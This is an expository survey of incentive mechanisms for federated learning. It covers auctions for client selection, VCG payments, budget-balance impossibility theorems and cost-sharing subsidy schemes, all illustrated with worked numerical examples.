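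In 1,000 simulated test auctions, with 50 clients by default, the learned auction reached higher welfare than the greedy one. Both beat an older spectrum auction based only on prices and channel conflicts. The learned auction was also less fair, because it was better at finding the few most valuable clients. None of these comparisons includes the true optimum, so they don't show how close any of the auctions comes to maximum welfare.

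A more recent learned auction, *Privacy as Commodity* (2026), gives up exact truthfulness. Clients sell the right to learn from their private data, and a neural network sets payments that scale with their bids. Because a client could raise its payment by asking for more, training penalises the network for regret, the most a client could have gained by lying. Honest bidding then becomes approximately the best choice, at least on the training examples. Jiao and colleagues' design is stricter about truthfulness but limits the network to monotone scores.

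### Two payment rules that reward lying

Le and colleagues rank bids by value minus cost per unit of radio resource, and accept them from the top until one doesn't fit. They describe their payment as the critical one. It equals the cost at which the winner would tie with the best client that would still lose if the winner had stayed away. The formula ignores whether the winner would still have fitted in at that cost.

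Take 10 channels and a server that values each client at 25, and leave the antennas aside.

| Client | Channels needed | Cost | Value minus cost, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 | 1 |

With honest bids, clients 1 and 2 win and use nine channels. Client 3 doesn't fit, so its utility is 0. If client 3 instead claims a cost of 12, its score rises to 3.25 and it wins by moving ahead of client 2. The rule bases client 3's payment on client 4, which would have been the best loser without client 3, and pays 25 − 4 × 1 = 21. Client 3 receives 4 more than its true cost, while welfare falls from 32 to 28. The correct payment would depend on client 2, which client 3 has to beat to win. That payment is 25 − 4 × 3 = 13, which is less than client 3's true cost, so client 3 would have no reason to lie.

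Zhou and colleagues make a similar slip in AFL, a more ambitious auction that sets the number of training rounds as well as selecting clients. Clients that train more thoroughly between rounds reduce the number of rounds needed, which depends on the least thorough winner. If that client's local training leaves a share θ of the gradient it started with in each round, the job takes 1/(1 − θ) rounds, which is two at θ = 0.5 and five at θ = 0.8. Zhou and colleagues solve a separate selection problem for every possible number of rounds, admitting only bids with local training thorough enough to finish in that number, and keep the cheapest solution.

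Within each problem, the server repeatedly hires the client with the lowest cost per unfilled round. In the paper's example, a job has three rounds and needs one client in each. Client 1 asks 2 for either the first or the second round, client 2 asks 6 for rounds two and three, and client 3 asks 5 for any two rounds. Their costs per round are 2, 3 and 2.5, so client 1 wins the first round and client 3 wins the other two. Each winner receives the runner-up's cost per round for every round it covers, which is 2.5 for client 1 and 2 × 3 = 6 for client 3.

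When the server hires clients one at a time, paying each winner the runner-up's bid can reward overbidding, because the runner-up at one step may win at the next. Suppose a round needs two clients and the bids are 1, 2 and 10. The server hires the client that bid 1 and pays it 2, then hires the client that bid 2 and pays it 10. If the first client had bid 3 instead, it would have been hired second and received 10. The critical payment for both winners is 10, because either would have won with any bid below that.

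Zhou and colleagues state as a theorem that their auction is truthful, and Le and colleagues claim the same for theirs, but the examples show that neither is. For a fixed number of rounds and one bid per client, both selection rules are monotone, so a server could keep them and recompute the payments by rerunning the whole selection, as Jiao and colleagues do. The simulations by Zhou, Le and their colleagues assumed honest bids, so the cost and welfare figures show how good the selections are, not what clients would do under the published payments.

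### How much welfare a greedy rule guarantees

With 1,000 clients, five bids each and 20 clients needed per round, Zhou and colleagues found that their method cost 10% less than a simpler greedy rule, 40% less than an online auction and 75% less than taking clients in order of their starting times. The 10% is a fairer comparison than the more prominent 75%. Where they could compare their method with the true optimum, it cost less than 1.3 times as much.

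The bound that they prove is much looser. It grows with the number of rounds, and at 26 rounds, where costs were lowest in one of their tests, it allows at least 3.8 times the lowest possible cost. (They put it at around 1.1, which fits the measurements but not the formula.)

An auction that keeps cost close to the minimum can still fall far short of maximum welfare. Suppose the model is worth 100 and the cheapest set of clients costs 60, so the maximum welfare is 40. If the auction picks a set that costs 1.3 times as much, or 78, welfare falls to 22.

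Le and colleagues prove that the greedy rule achieves at least about half of the maximum welfare if every client's bids are of equal size and small relative to the base station's supply. If the largest bid takes half the supply, the guarantee drops to a third. The proof treats channels and antennas as one pool, and it can fail when the channels run out while most antennas are unused. In simulations with 10 to 50 clients, welfare was below the optimum but well above the guaranteed minimum. Le and colleagues also report welfare 400% higher than with fixed prices and first-come, first-served hiring. That margin depends on the fixed price. As they raised it, welfare under fixed prices first rose and then fell to zero, but the greedy auction achieved higher welfare at every price they tested.

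Such a guarantee is possible because each client in that auction has a separate value, so the server can subtract each client's cost from its value and add up the results. When clients' data overlap, each client is worth less if others have already joined, a property called submodularity. Deng and colleagues point out that no fast method can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum welfare. Welfare is value minus cost, so a small error in a large value can wipe out a small surplus.

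The best-known remaining guarantee is a welfare of at least 63% of the best set's value, minus that set's full cost. If the best set is worth 100 and costs 10, this guarantees about 53 out of a possible 90. If it costs 60, the guarantee is about 3 out of 40. Deng and colleagues raise that 3 to about 9 with a sharper analysis, and show how to turn a family of greedy rules into auctions with the same guarantee. These auctions are truthful, and the server never pays more than the clients are worth to it. One of the rules also works when clients arrive one at a time and the server must decide immediately. It hires a client if the value they add is more than twice their cost, and guarantees a welfare of at least half the best set's value, minus that set's full cost.

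A limited budget weakens the guarantee further. In the four-client auction, a server with only 8 to spend couldn't make the VCG payments of 10, though the work costs 5. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first auction with a welfare guarantee for this case. The server first offers every client the whole budget, then lowers the offers round by round according to what each client would add to the set so far. A client leaves for good when its offer is too low. The honest strategy is easy to understand because a client only has to stay while the offer covers its cost and never has to state that cost.

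If adding a client never lowers the value, the auction guarantees welfare of at least 8.77% of the best set's value, minus that set's full cost and a small error. If adding a client can lower the value, the percentage falls to 3.28%. Both worst-case guarantees are very weak, because the first is above zero only if the best set is worth more than 11 times its cost, and the second only if it is worth more than 30 times its cost.

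### When an extra client makes the model worse

Recent work on federated learning itself casts more doubt on the assumption that each client has a separate value. In Tan, Liu and colleagues' *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025), where the clients are cars, the server tracks how much training data each label has had so far and places a higher value on clients whose data fill the gaps. It pays by a VCG-style rule in every round and takes a deposit to keep winners from dropping out before they deliver their updates.

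The scheme's accuracy was 2% to 61% higher than that of other ways of choosing clients. It reached its target accuracy in 20% to 75% of the rounds they needed, using 32% to 87% of the energy. These training gains don't show how close the auction comes to maximum welfare. The auction is truthful only within a single round, so a client with rare data might still do better to sit out a few rounds until the server is short of that data.

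Here an extra client is worth more or less depending on the company. It can also do harm. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive a formula for the error of a shared linear model trained by K clients:

ε = (dγ²/K²) · Σ 1/D_k + ((K − 1)/K) · σ²

D_k is the number of samples client k has, d the number of features, γ² the noise in the data and σ² how much clients' data differ from one another. The first part is the error from having too little data. The second is the error from serving clients whose data differ, and it is zero for a client that trains alone.

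Suppose all clients draw from the same source, so σ² is zero, and one client with 300 samples trains alone. The sum in the formula is then 1/300. If a client with 50 samples joins, the error becomes (1/300 + 1/50)/4, which is 75% higher. The newcomer needs at least 100 samples, a third of what the first client has, to avoid raising the error.

More newcomers can eventually undo the harm. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 Raspberry Pi computers as clients. Five had 300 images of handwritten digits each. When clients with 50 images joined one by one, the error rose until four had joined, then began to fall. By the formula, 20 small clients must join before the error returns to its original level, but the experiment had only ten.

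This harm depends on the server giving every client's model equal weight, as the formula assumes. Standard federated averaging weights models by sample count instead, so the first part of the error would depend only on the total number of samples, and would fall from 1/300 to 1/350 when the small client joins. The second part is harder to remove because it reflects real differences between the clients.

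When σ² is above zero, a client's effect depends on whether it has more than dγ²/σ² samples. Clients above that size may help at first but do harm once enough of them have joined, while smaller clients may do harm at first but help once enough have joined. The guarantee of Cui and colleagues allows for extra clients that do harm, as long as returns keep diminishing, but it doesn't cover clients that do harm at first and help later. A greedy server would never hire those clients either, because it stops at the first client that lowers welfare, before enough have joined to help.

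Jiao and colleagues' auction already allows for some of this, since clients with unusual data lower the accuracy on its fitted curve. The greedy version then ignores this effect by scoring each group as if all the clients were alike. VCG itself doesn't need a separate value for each client. It works with any value for any set of clients, but the server then has to know the value of every set and search through all of them.

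### Selling the model to those who don't train it

Li and colleagues avoid the search by working out in advance which types of client should train. If no type has more than dγ²/σ² samples, the best plan is for all or none of the clients of each type to train. If some types have more, only clients of those types train, and possibly not all of them. Clients that don't train buy a copy of the model. Copies cost nothing to make, so welfare is highest when every client gets one.

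A mechanism called SWAN sets the payments. Suppose 20 clients each value the model at 10, and the best plan is for five of them to train at a cost of 4 each. Welfare is 200 − 20 = 180, or 9 per client. SWAN sets the price of a copy at 1, so each of the 15 clients that buy one has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. It splits the 15 it collects among the five that train, so each receives 3 and also has a utility of 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. The budget balances, and the equal split is also the best outcome for every p-mean.

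When the group is not at the best plan, each client's utility is a share of a measure of the group's welfare, so a client that moves the group towards the plan gains along with everyone else. If that measure would fall before rising as clients of one type join, SWAN replaces it with one that rises linearly from no clients of that type to all of them. Each client that joins then increases its own utility, even while the model is getting worse.

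In the experiments, SWAN's welfare was up to 352% higher than the best that existing federated learning could reach. But in that baseline only clients that train get the model, and much of the gain comes from giving copies to the others, which any server could do. Two other payment schemes that also sell copies provide a better test of SWAN itself. They did about as well as SWAN when training costs were low. As costs rose, one declined quickly and the other stopped attracting any clients, while SWAN kept the highest welfare throughout.

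SWAN requires the server to know the training cost of each type of client in advance, so it does not replace an auction. In the example, a client with a training cost of 4 receives a reward of 4.9 instead of 3 if it persuades the server that its cost is 6.

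## Can a mechanism be truthful, efficient and budget-balanced at once?

SWAN can balance its budget because the server already knows what training costs each client. When only the clients know their costs or payoffs, no payment scheme can in general be truthful, always choose the welfare-maximising outcome and balance the budget exactly at the same time.

### A training run that costs 10

Suppose a training run costs 10, and the resulting model would give each of two hospitals a payoff of 8. Each hospital's payoff is known only to itself. Training adds 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 to welfare, so it should go ahead.

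The VCG mechanism charges each hospital the loss it causes everyone else, including whoever pays for the run. Without A, there would be no training, because B's payoff of 8 doesn't cover the cost of 10. With A, the others get B's payoff of 8 and bear the cost, so they lose 2. A therefore pays 2, and so does B. Together they pay 4, which leaves a deficit of 6.

As in the procurement auctions, neither hospital can gain by lying. But each ends up with a utility of 8 − 2 = 6, the whole gain from training. Together they have 12, although training created only 6, so the other 6 has to come from outside. The hospitals have no buyer who can afford the payments, as there was in those auctions.

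The hospitals could avoid the deficit by agreeing to pay 5 each whenever the run goes ahead, plus a VCG charge for any hospital whose report changes the decision. If each hospital's payoff is 8, neither report changes the decision and the budget balances. But suppose A's payoff is 3 and B's is 8. Training is still worthwhile, because the total payoff of 11 exceeds the cost of 10, but A pays 5 for a model worth 3 to it. The run goes ahead only because of B's report, so B pays 5 plus the 2 that A loses. Together the hospitals pay 12, which is 2 more than the run costs, and returning the extra 2 to them might give them a reason to lie.

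### Without outside money, even compulsory schemes fail

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule can make honest reporting best for every client whatever the others report, always choose the welfare-maximising outcome, and always make the payments balance exactly. Their theorem applies when each client's utility is its payoff plus or minus money, and payoffs can vary freely. It holds even if clients can be forced to join.

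The two hospitals show why. Suppose each hospital's payoff can be any number from 0 to 10. Under a truthful rule, A's report can affect A's payment only by changing the decision, since otherwise A would send the cheapest report that led to the same decision. The rule must also make A want training exactly when A's payoff is at least 10 minus B's. So A must pay 6 more with training than without it if B reports 4, and 2 more if B reports 8.

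Let a₄ and a₈ be what A pays if it does not train and B reports 4 or 8 respectively, and let b₄ and b₈ be what B pays if it does not train and A reports 4 or 8.

| A's payoff | B's payoff | Training? | What a balanced budget requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No | a₄ + b₄ = 0 |
| 8 | 4 | Yes | (a₄ + 6) + (b₈ + 2) = 10, so a₄ + b₈ = 2 |
| 4 | 8 | Yes | (a₈ + 2) + (b₄ + 6) = 10, so a₈ + b₄ = 2 |
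| 8 | 8 | Yes | (a₈ + 2) + (b₈ + 2) = 10, so a₈ + b₈ = 6 |

Adding the top and bottom rows gives a₄ + a₈ + b₄ + b₈ = 6. Adding the two middle rows gives 4 for the same sum, so no charges can balance the budget in all four cases.

Green and Laffont had already shown that when clients may have any preferences, every truthful and efficient rule is VCG plus a payment to or from each client that doesn't depend on that client's own report. Holmstrom (1979) extended this to many smaller sets of preferences, so ruling out far-fetched preferences usually doesn't make other rules possible.

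A rule can be truthful and budget-balanced if it gives up a little efficiency. Suppose a third hospital, D, has no say in the decision and receives whatever money is left over. A and B can then use the scheme with equal cost shares, and when their payoffs are 3 and 8, D gets the extra 2. However, the rule ignores D's payoff. If A's payoff is 3, B's is 6 and D's is 5, training would add 4 to welfare, but it doesn't happen because A's and B's payoffs total only 9, less than the cost of 10. Every truthful, budget-balanced rule that makes no random choices needs a member like D. In a large consortium, one member's payoff matters little, and the best such rules lose almost no efficiency.

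### When clients can also refuse to join

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a similar result for one buyer and one seller of a single item. Honesty only has to be best on average, assuming the other side is honest too, but both sides must also be willing to take part once they know their own values. Each side's value is private, independent of the other's and drawn from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no scheme without an outside subsidy produces a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

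The theorem applies to the two hospitals if B carries out the run and A pays towards it. B is then the seller, with a cost of 10 minus its own payoff, and A is the buyer. Suppose each payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the hospitals trained whenever their payoffs added up to at least 10, average welfare would be 1.67. Under the best voluntary scheme without a subsidy, they train only when the payoffs add up to at least 12.5, and average welfare is 1.41. Hospitals with payoffs of 4 and 8 would then not train the model, although it would be worth 2 more than it cost.

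The impossibility depends on the overlap. If both hospitals were certain to have payoffs of at least 5, they could split the cost. Economists are still working out the exceptions. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when two parties can trade two assets efficiently, which depends on who owns what and whether the assets complement each other.

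### Honest on average

The expected-externality mechanism, which Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979, is efficient and exactly budget-balanced but not truthful in dominant strategies. Each hospital pays the other the average gain it gets from the other's report.

Suppose again that payoffs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and that the hospitals split the cost of 10 equally. If A reports 8, the run goes ahead whenever B's payoff is at least 2, and B gains 0.8 on average after paying its half. If A reports 4, B's payoff must be at least 6, and B gains 1.2 on average. The same figures apply to A's average gain when B makes these reports. So when A reports 8 and B reports 4, B pays A 0.8 and A pays B 1.2. Including the cost shares, A pays 5.4 and B pays 4.6, a total of 10.

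A's average utility now includes what B gains, so A wants the decision that is best for both and reports honestly. A's payment to B depends only on B's report. But this works only if A believes that B is honest and the designer knows how likely each payoff is, which is hard to know for a model that nobody has trained before.

The mechanism also fails to attract some hospitals. In the example, B pays 4.6 for a model worth 4. A hospital with a payoff below about 4.1 expects to lose by joining, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that some hospitals must. Before learning its payoff, though, each hospital expects to gain 0.83. A consortium could therefore use the mechanism if its members signed up before they knew what the model would be worth to them and couldn't leave afterwards.

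### Paying clients what their data cost

Clients may also hold private information about their data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, by Ariel Procaccia, Han Shao and Itai Shapira, studies clients whose data differ, so both the number of samples and who supplies them matter. In one experiment, they trained models on samples of two people's handwriting. For any fixed number of samples, the model did better on the first writer's test data when more came from that writer.

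In this model, each client wants the error on its own kind of data to be at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A client gains 1 from meeting this target and nothing from missing it. Every client could meet its target alone at a cost of less than 1, so welfare is highest under the cheapest plan that meets every target.

Without a coordinator, the clients may have no stable set of choices. In an example with three clients, one sample from client 2 is enough for client 1, one from client 3 is enough for client 2, and one from client 1 is enough for client 3. Each wants to contribute exactly when the client it relies on doesn't, which can't hold for all three at once. (An equilibrium always exists if clients can choose at random.)

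Even the best equilibrium can be wasteful. Suppose Alice's data contain many rare kinds of case, at most one of which needs an unusual label. Bob occasionally sees a case that reveals whether any of them needs one. Bob meets his own target without any data, so in equilibrium he supplies none, and Alice must keep sampling until she has seen every rare kind. If Bob sampled until he saw the revealing case, Alice would have to find at most one rare kind.

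The price of stability is the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to that of the lowest-cost plan. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit and grows with the logarithm of 1/ε as the error target ε shrinks. In their example it grows very slowly. By the counts in the proof, at 95% confidence, Bob's help saves nothing until ε falls below 1/800. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the equilibrium costs about 1.8 times as much as cooperation, and a tenfold gap would require an ε of around 10⁻³⁸.

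Finding the cheapest plan is also hard. Each training example rules out the candidate models that get it wrong, and the server needs enough samples to rule out every model that is too inaccurate for some client. This resembles set cover, the problem of finding the fewest subsets that together contain everything. Procaccia and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of samples is enough, even with a single client.

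They therefore settle for an approximation. Suppose a bad model is wrong on a share d_i of client i's data, and client i supplies m_i samples. The probability that all the samples miss the model's mistakes is the product of (1 − d_i)^m_i over the clients. Keeping this at or below δ means

Σ m_i · log(1/(1 − d_i)) ≥ log(1/δ)

This condition is linear in the m_i, so a linear program, a standard and fast optimisation method, can find the cheapest plan that satisfies it for each bad model. The server then scales the plan up to rule out all the bad models at once. For a finite set of H candidate models, the cost is at most (1 + log H / log(1/δ)) times the minimum.

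With 50 models and 95% confidence, that limit is 2.3. In tests on handwriting, the plans cost 1.67 times the minimum with five candidate models and 4.2 times with 50. The second figure exceeds the limit, so the confidence target was presumably lower. A factor of 4.2 can use up most of the welfare. If ten clients meet their targets and the cheapest plan costs 2, welfare is 8, but it falls to 1.6 when the plan costs 4.2 times as much.

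Under the payment rule, each client reports what its data look like, the server computes the plan, and each client receives the cost of its samples plus a constant. If the plan meets a client's target, that client's utility is 1 plus the constant, however many samples it supplied. An honest report guarantees this, so a client can't gain by lying. The server must know the cost per sample, for example from a labelling contract, and be able to check that clients deliver their samples.

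The server needs money to pay for all the samples. It can set negative constants, which work as membership fees. But the plan's cost depends on each client's report and that client's fee can't, so the fees may not cover the cost. For example, two fees of 5 cover a plan that costs 10 but not one that costs 12.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, in a limited class, no other rule is truthful. Their proof covers only two clients and contribution-based payments, where a client's own report affects its payment only through the plan. It also requires an approximation with enough slack that a client can change its report and move the plan by one sample while its target is still met. If the payment then changed by more or less than the cost of that sample, the client would prefer one of the two reports whatever the truth was. They show that their linear program has this slack in some cases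 when both clients supply many samples. Within this class, truthfulness requires either an outside budget or fees that may not match the cost.

### Stopping clients from exaggerating their updates

Clients can also misreport during training. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients and a model with a single parameter x. The clients' losses are x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. With honest updates, training ends at x = 1.25, which minimises the total loss. If the first client triples every update, training ends at x = 0.94. The first client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the third client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39, and the total rises from 9.88 to 10.46.

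VCG payments can remove a client's incentive to exaggerate its updates. In *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, Zhang, Wei and Berry charge each client the amount by which it raises the others' total loss. Without the first client, the others would choose x = 1.5 and have a total loss of 8. If the first client is honest, x is 1.25 and the others' loss is 8.31, so it pays 0.31. If it triples its updates, their loss is 9.58 and it pays 1.58. Its own loss plus the payment is then 2.46, compared with 1.88 if it is honest.

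Here VCG collects too much instead of too little. There are no training costs to cover, and the other clients always do at least as well when they choose the model without the client being charged, so no charge is negative. In the example, the four clients pay 2.13 in total. The server keeps this money, so the budget balances only in the weak sense.

To compute the charges exactly, the server would have to retrain the model without each client in turn. Zhang, Wei and Berry instead take a few gradient steps from the finished model without the client, and use the gradients to add up the change in the other clients' loss. Removing one client out of many barely changes the best model, so a few steps are enough, and with very many clients none are needed.

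This makes honesty and participation only probably and approximately worthwhile. The clients have samples of their data but don't know the true distribution, and the guarantee compares upper limits on the expected loss, not the loss itself. A client's possible gain from cheating shrinks as each client's dataset grows, but not as more clients join. The guarantee is therefore weak for phones with little data each, which are the clients the scheme is meant for. The guarantee also leaves out the cost of computing and collecting data, so it doesn't address free-riding.

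Chakarov and colleagues balance the budget exactly with a cruder charge. At each step, a client pays a constant C times the difference between the squared length of its update and the average squared length of the others' updates. If the squared lengths are 9, 4 and 2, the first client pays 6C, the second receives 1.5C and the third receives 4.5C. Tripling an update multiplies its squared length by nine, so exaggeration quickly becomes expensive.

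Honesty is then approximately a client's best strategy if all the others are honest, which is a weaker property than strategy-proofness. The proof also requires bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The server must double C to halve the amount of exaggeration that still benefits a client. Honest clients may have to pay too, because a client with unusual data tends to send longer updates.

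The larger problem is that a client can also shorten its update. A client that sends nothing has an update of length zero, so the others pay it. The proof rules this out by assuming that clients can only lengthen their updates or add noise. The scheme discourages exaggeration but rewards free-riding, unless another rule forces clients to do the work.

In the experiments, one of three clients exaggerated its updates while the others were honest. With a large enough C, exaggerating didn't benefit that client on image recognition or on predicting the next character in Shakespeare. On the third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, exaggerating brought little benefit even without the charge.

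Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, offer a choice between honesty and balance. Under one version of their payments, reporting honestly in each round is best if the others do the same, but the payments don't add up to zero. The other version charges clients that contribute less than average and pays those that contribute more. This balances the budget, and in equilibrium every client contributes all its data, but honest reporting may no longer be best. All the data is also the wrong target if data is expensive, as it is for the two hospitals. Doshi and colleagues leave costs out of their measure of welfare. (Their table of earlier work lists the payments of Procaccia and colleagues as budget-balanced, although that paper discusses the lack of balance as a drawback.)

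### Honest costs through a lottery

In *FACT or Fiction*, Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) try to get clients to report their cost per sample honestly. Each client pays the server a fee equal to what it gains from the others' data, so it collects as much data as it would if it trained alone. After training, the server puts the clients into random groups of three. In each group, the client that reported the middle cost wins three times the average fee, calculated without its own fee.

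A client's reported cost affects only its chance of winning, which is highest when the client reports the median cost. Bornstein and colleagues assume clients know nothing about each other's costs, so each believes its own cost is equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. Each client therefore takes its own cost to be the median and reports it honestly.

That belief is unlikely in practice. Suppose three hospitals have costs of 1, 2 and 3 per sample. If the cheapest knows its costs are the lowest, it can report 2.5 and win. Bornstein and colleagues motivate the scheme with a small hospital that has trouble collecting data and so probably knows its costs are above average. The experiments can't test this, because they drew the other clients' costs from a distribution centred on each client's own.

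The scheme is also designed to reach less than the maximum welfare. In the original example, each of the two hospitals has a payoff of 2√S and a cost of 1 per sample. If each supplies the one sample it would have collected alone, welfare is 3.66, compared with 3 under free-riding and a maximum of 4. With ten hospitals, welfare would be 53, compared with 19 under free-riding and a maximum of 100.

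The server needs no outside money and keeps a small share of the fees. With 30 identical clients, it pays the winners 29 of the 30 fees it collects. Two thirds of the clients lose the lottery and end up as well off as if they had trained alone, while the winners share nearly all the gains from working together. In a test with ten simulated hospitals diagnosing skin cancer, Bornstein and colleagues report losses 66% lower than training alone, but this is an average over winners and losers.

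### A double auction for several servers

When several servers want the same clients' data, buyers and sellers both have private information. Wang and Yen's *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning* gives the example of research institutes that each train their own diagnostic model on data from the same medical providers. It proposes an iterative double auction, in which servers bid for data and computing power, clients bid to supply them, and a neutral broker adjusts the prices.

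In each round, the broker announces prices, and the servers and clients send the bids that suit them best at those prices. The broker works out an allocation from the bids and raises the price of anything in short supply. The rounds end when the bids hardly change. A server pays the price times the quantity it gets. A client receives the price times the quantity it supplies, less a deduction when it has reached its capacity. The broker keeps the deduction, so the budget balances in the weak sense. In simulations, the auction reached the maximum welfare within a few rounds, and the clients earned slightly more than their costs. The simulations calculated welfare from formulas and didn't train any models.

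Wang and Yen claim that the auction is efficient, voluntary, budget-balanced and incentive compatible, which seems to contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite. Their claim depends on the assumption that bidders are price-takers, who choose their best bids at the announced prices and ignore the effect of those bids on later prices. Wang and Yen argue that bidders lack the information to predict that effect.

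A bidder that predicts how its bid will affect the price can gain by lying. Suppose one server buys data from one client. When the server has q units, one more is worth 12 − q to it and costs the client q. If both take the price as given, they trade 6 units at a price of 6, and each has a utility of 18. If the server instead bids as if another unit were worth only 8 − q, they trade 4 units at a price of 4. The server's utility rises to 24, the client's falls to 8, and welfare drops from 36 to 32.

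With thousands of phones and many servers, one bidder hardly affects the price, so it loses little by ignoring its effect. But Wang and Yen's simulations have four to 12 clients, and a group of hospitals would be about as small. In a market that size, each bidder can move the price and learn how by changing its bid between rounds.

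## How can taxes and subsidies among clients bring about efficient contributions?

The VCG mechanism and its relatives require clients to report private information, and most of their difficulties come from getting honest reports. Economists have a simpler scheme for public goods that doesn't require anyone to report their payoff. The server looks at what each client has spent on its contribution, taxes those that spent less than average and pays the money to those that spent more. Murhekar and colleagues applied this scheme to federated learning and concluded that it leads selfish clients to maximise every p-mean at once. This is true if all clients value the model alike and have the same costs. Their theorem also covers clients whose costs differ, but it is false for them.

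### Rewarding deviations from the average

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed that governments reward people who contribute more than the mean and penalise those who contribute less. He wanted the scheme to work even if people "see through the government budget constraint", meaning they realise their own taxes pay for the subsidies.

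In the two-hospital example, each hospital has a payoff of 2√S and a cost of 1 per sample. Suppose the server refunds half the cost of every sample and raises the money by charging both hospitals equally. When hospital A adds a sample, it gets 0.5 back but its charge rises by 0.25, so the sample costs it 0.75. The hospitals reach the efficient total of four samples if neither takes this increase in its charge into account, but stop at 1.78 if both do.

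Refunding half of each hospital's cost out of equal charges is the same as paying each hospital half the difference between its cost and the mean cost. If the server pays the whole difference, an extra sample brings A a refund of 1 and raises its charge by 0.5. The sample then costs A 0.5 after all payments, and the hospitals reach four samples even though they know that their own charges fund the refunds.

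Falkinger and three co-authors later tested the scheme in the laboratory. In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* (2000), they point out that the budget balances whatever individuals contribute, and that an efficient level of contributions can be a Nash equilibrium.

### The payment rule

In the version of Murhekar and colleagues, the server compares each client's cost with the average cost of the other clients and pays it a fraction β of the difference:

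p_i = β · ( c_i(s_i) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} c_j(s_j) )

A client that spent less than the others' average has a negative p_i, so it pays. The payments always add up to zero, because each client's cost enters its own payment with a factor of β and each of the other n − 1 payments with a factor of −β/(n − 1).

The gap between a client's cost and the others' average is n/(n − 1) times its gap to the mean of the whole group, so paying each client its full deviation from the group mean is the same as setting β = 1 − 1/n. At this rate, a client bears 1/n of its own cost after the subsidy and pays a tax of 1/n of the other clients' total cost, so the clients split the total bill equally. If every sample costs c, each client bears cS/n, regardless of who collected the samples.

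For two hospitals, β is 1/2.

| Samples from A and B | Payment to A | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

In the last row, B keeps a promise to supply two samples and A supplies none. Without payments, A gained by breaking the promise, with a utility of 2.83 instead of 2, but with payments it loses. Each hospital's utility is now 2√S − S/2, which peaks at S = 4, so both want a total of four samples and neither cares who collects them. With ten hospitals and β = 0.9, each one's utility is 2√S − S/10. The total rises to 100 samples, and welfare rises to 100 from 19 under free-riding.

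The rate must be neither too low nor too high. At a rate of β, an extra sample costs the hospital that collects it 1 − β, so the hospitals stop at S = 1/(1 − β)². At β = 0.25 they collect 1.78 samples and welfare is 3.56. At β = 0.75 they collect 16 samples at a cost of 16, which equals their combined payoff, so welfare is zero. The budget-balanced payments of Doshi and colleagues follow the same formula, but with numbers of samples in place of costs and a rate so high that every client gains from each extra sample.

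### Why one equilibrium can be best for every p

It seems odd that one outcome could be best both for the average client and for the worst-off one. Usually these two aims conflict. Here they don't, because at β = 1 − 1/n and with equal unit costs, a client's utility depends on nothing but the total:

u_i = a_i(S) − cS/n

Suppose that in equilibrium every client contributes something and none contributes its maximum. Then no client gains by adding or withdrawing a sample, so the total S maximises each client's utility. A p-mean can rise only if some client's utility rises, so S also maximises every p-mean, including the utility of the worst-off client.

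The equilibrium also meets Samuelson's condition, because each client's marginal payoff is c/n and the n marginal payoffs add up to the marginal cost, c. Therefore, no payment scheme could achieve higher social welfare.

For p below 1, Murhekar and colleagues make a narrower claim, that an equilibrium maximises the p-mean among outcomes under the same payment formula. Suppose hospital B also receives a grant of 3 for belonging to the consortium, whatever anyone contributes. The scheme still produces four samples, and the utilities are 2 and 5, with a Nash welfare of √10 ≈ 3.16. If B supplied all four samples and no money changed hands, the utilities would be 4 and 3, with a Nash welfare of √12 ≈ 3.46. The comparison excludes that outcome because the payment formula fixes equal shares of the cost. The formula therefore cannot make up for other differences between the clients.

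### The theorem for unequal costs

Murhekar and colleagues wanted a result that also covers clients with different costs. In their model, client i pays c_i for each sample, possibly plus a fixed amount. The client starts with a budget, and its utility can be any continuous, concave function of the money it has left and the total S. Money can therefore matter more to a client that has little of it.

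They then choose β to fit the costs. Let C be the sum of the unit costs c_i, and let A be 1 divided by the sum of the 1/c_i. The rate β\* is the smaller solution of

C·β² − (A·n·(n − 2) + C)·β + A·(n − 1)² = 0

β\* provably lies between 0 and 1 − 1/n, and equals 1 − 1/n if all unit costs are equal. With two clients, β\* is the lower unit cost divided by the sum of the two, so it is 1/3 for costs of 1 and 2.

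Their main result, Theorem 4.1, is that the scheme has a Nash equilibrium for every β from 0 to 1, and that at β = β\*, any equilibrium in which all clients contribute a positive amount maximises the p-mean, for every p up to 1, among all plans in which everyone contributes.

The theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on the total number of samples and increase with it, that costs are linear, and that the server knows the costs. The server doesn't need to know the payoffs, which is the scheme's main advantage over VCG, since a hospital's cost of labelling a scan is much easier to look up than the value it places on a better model.

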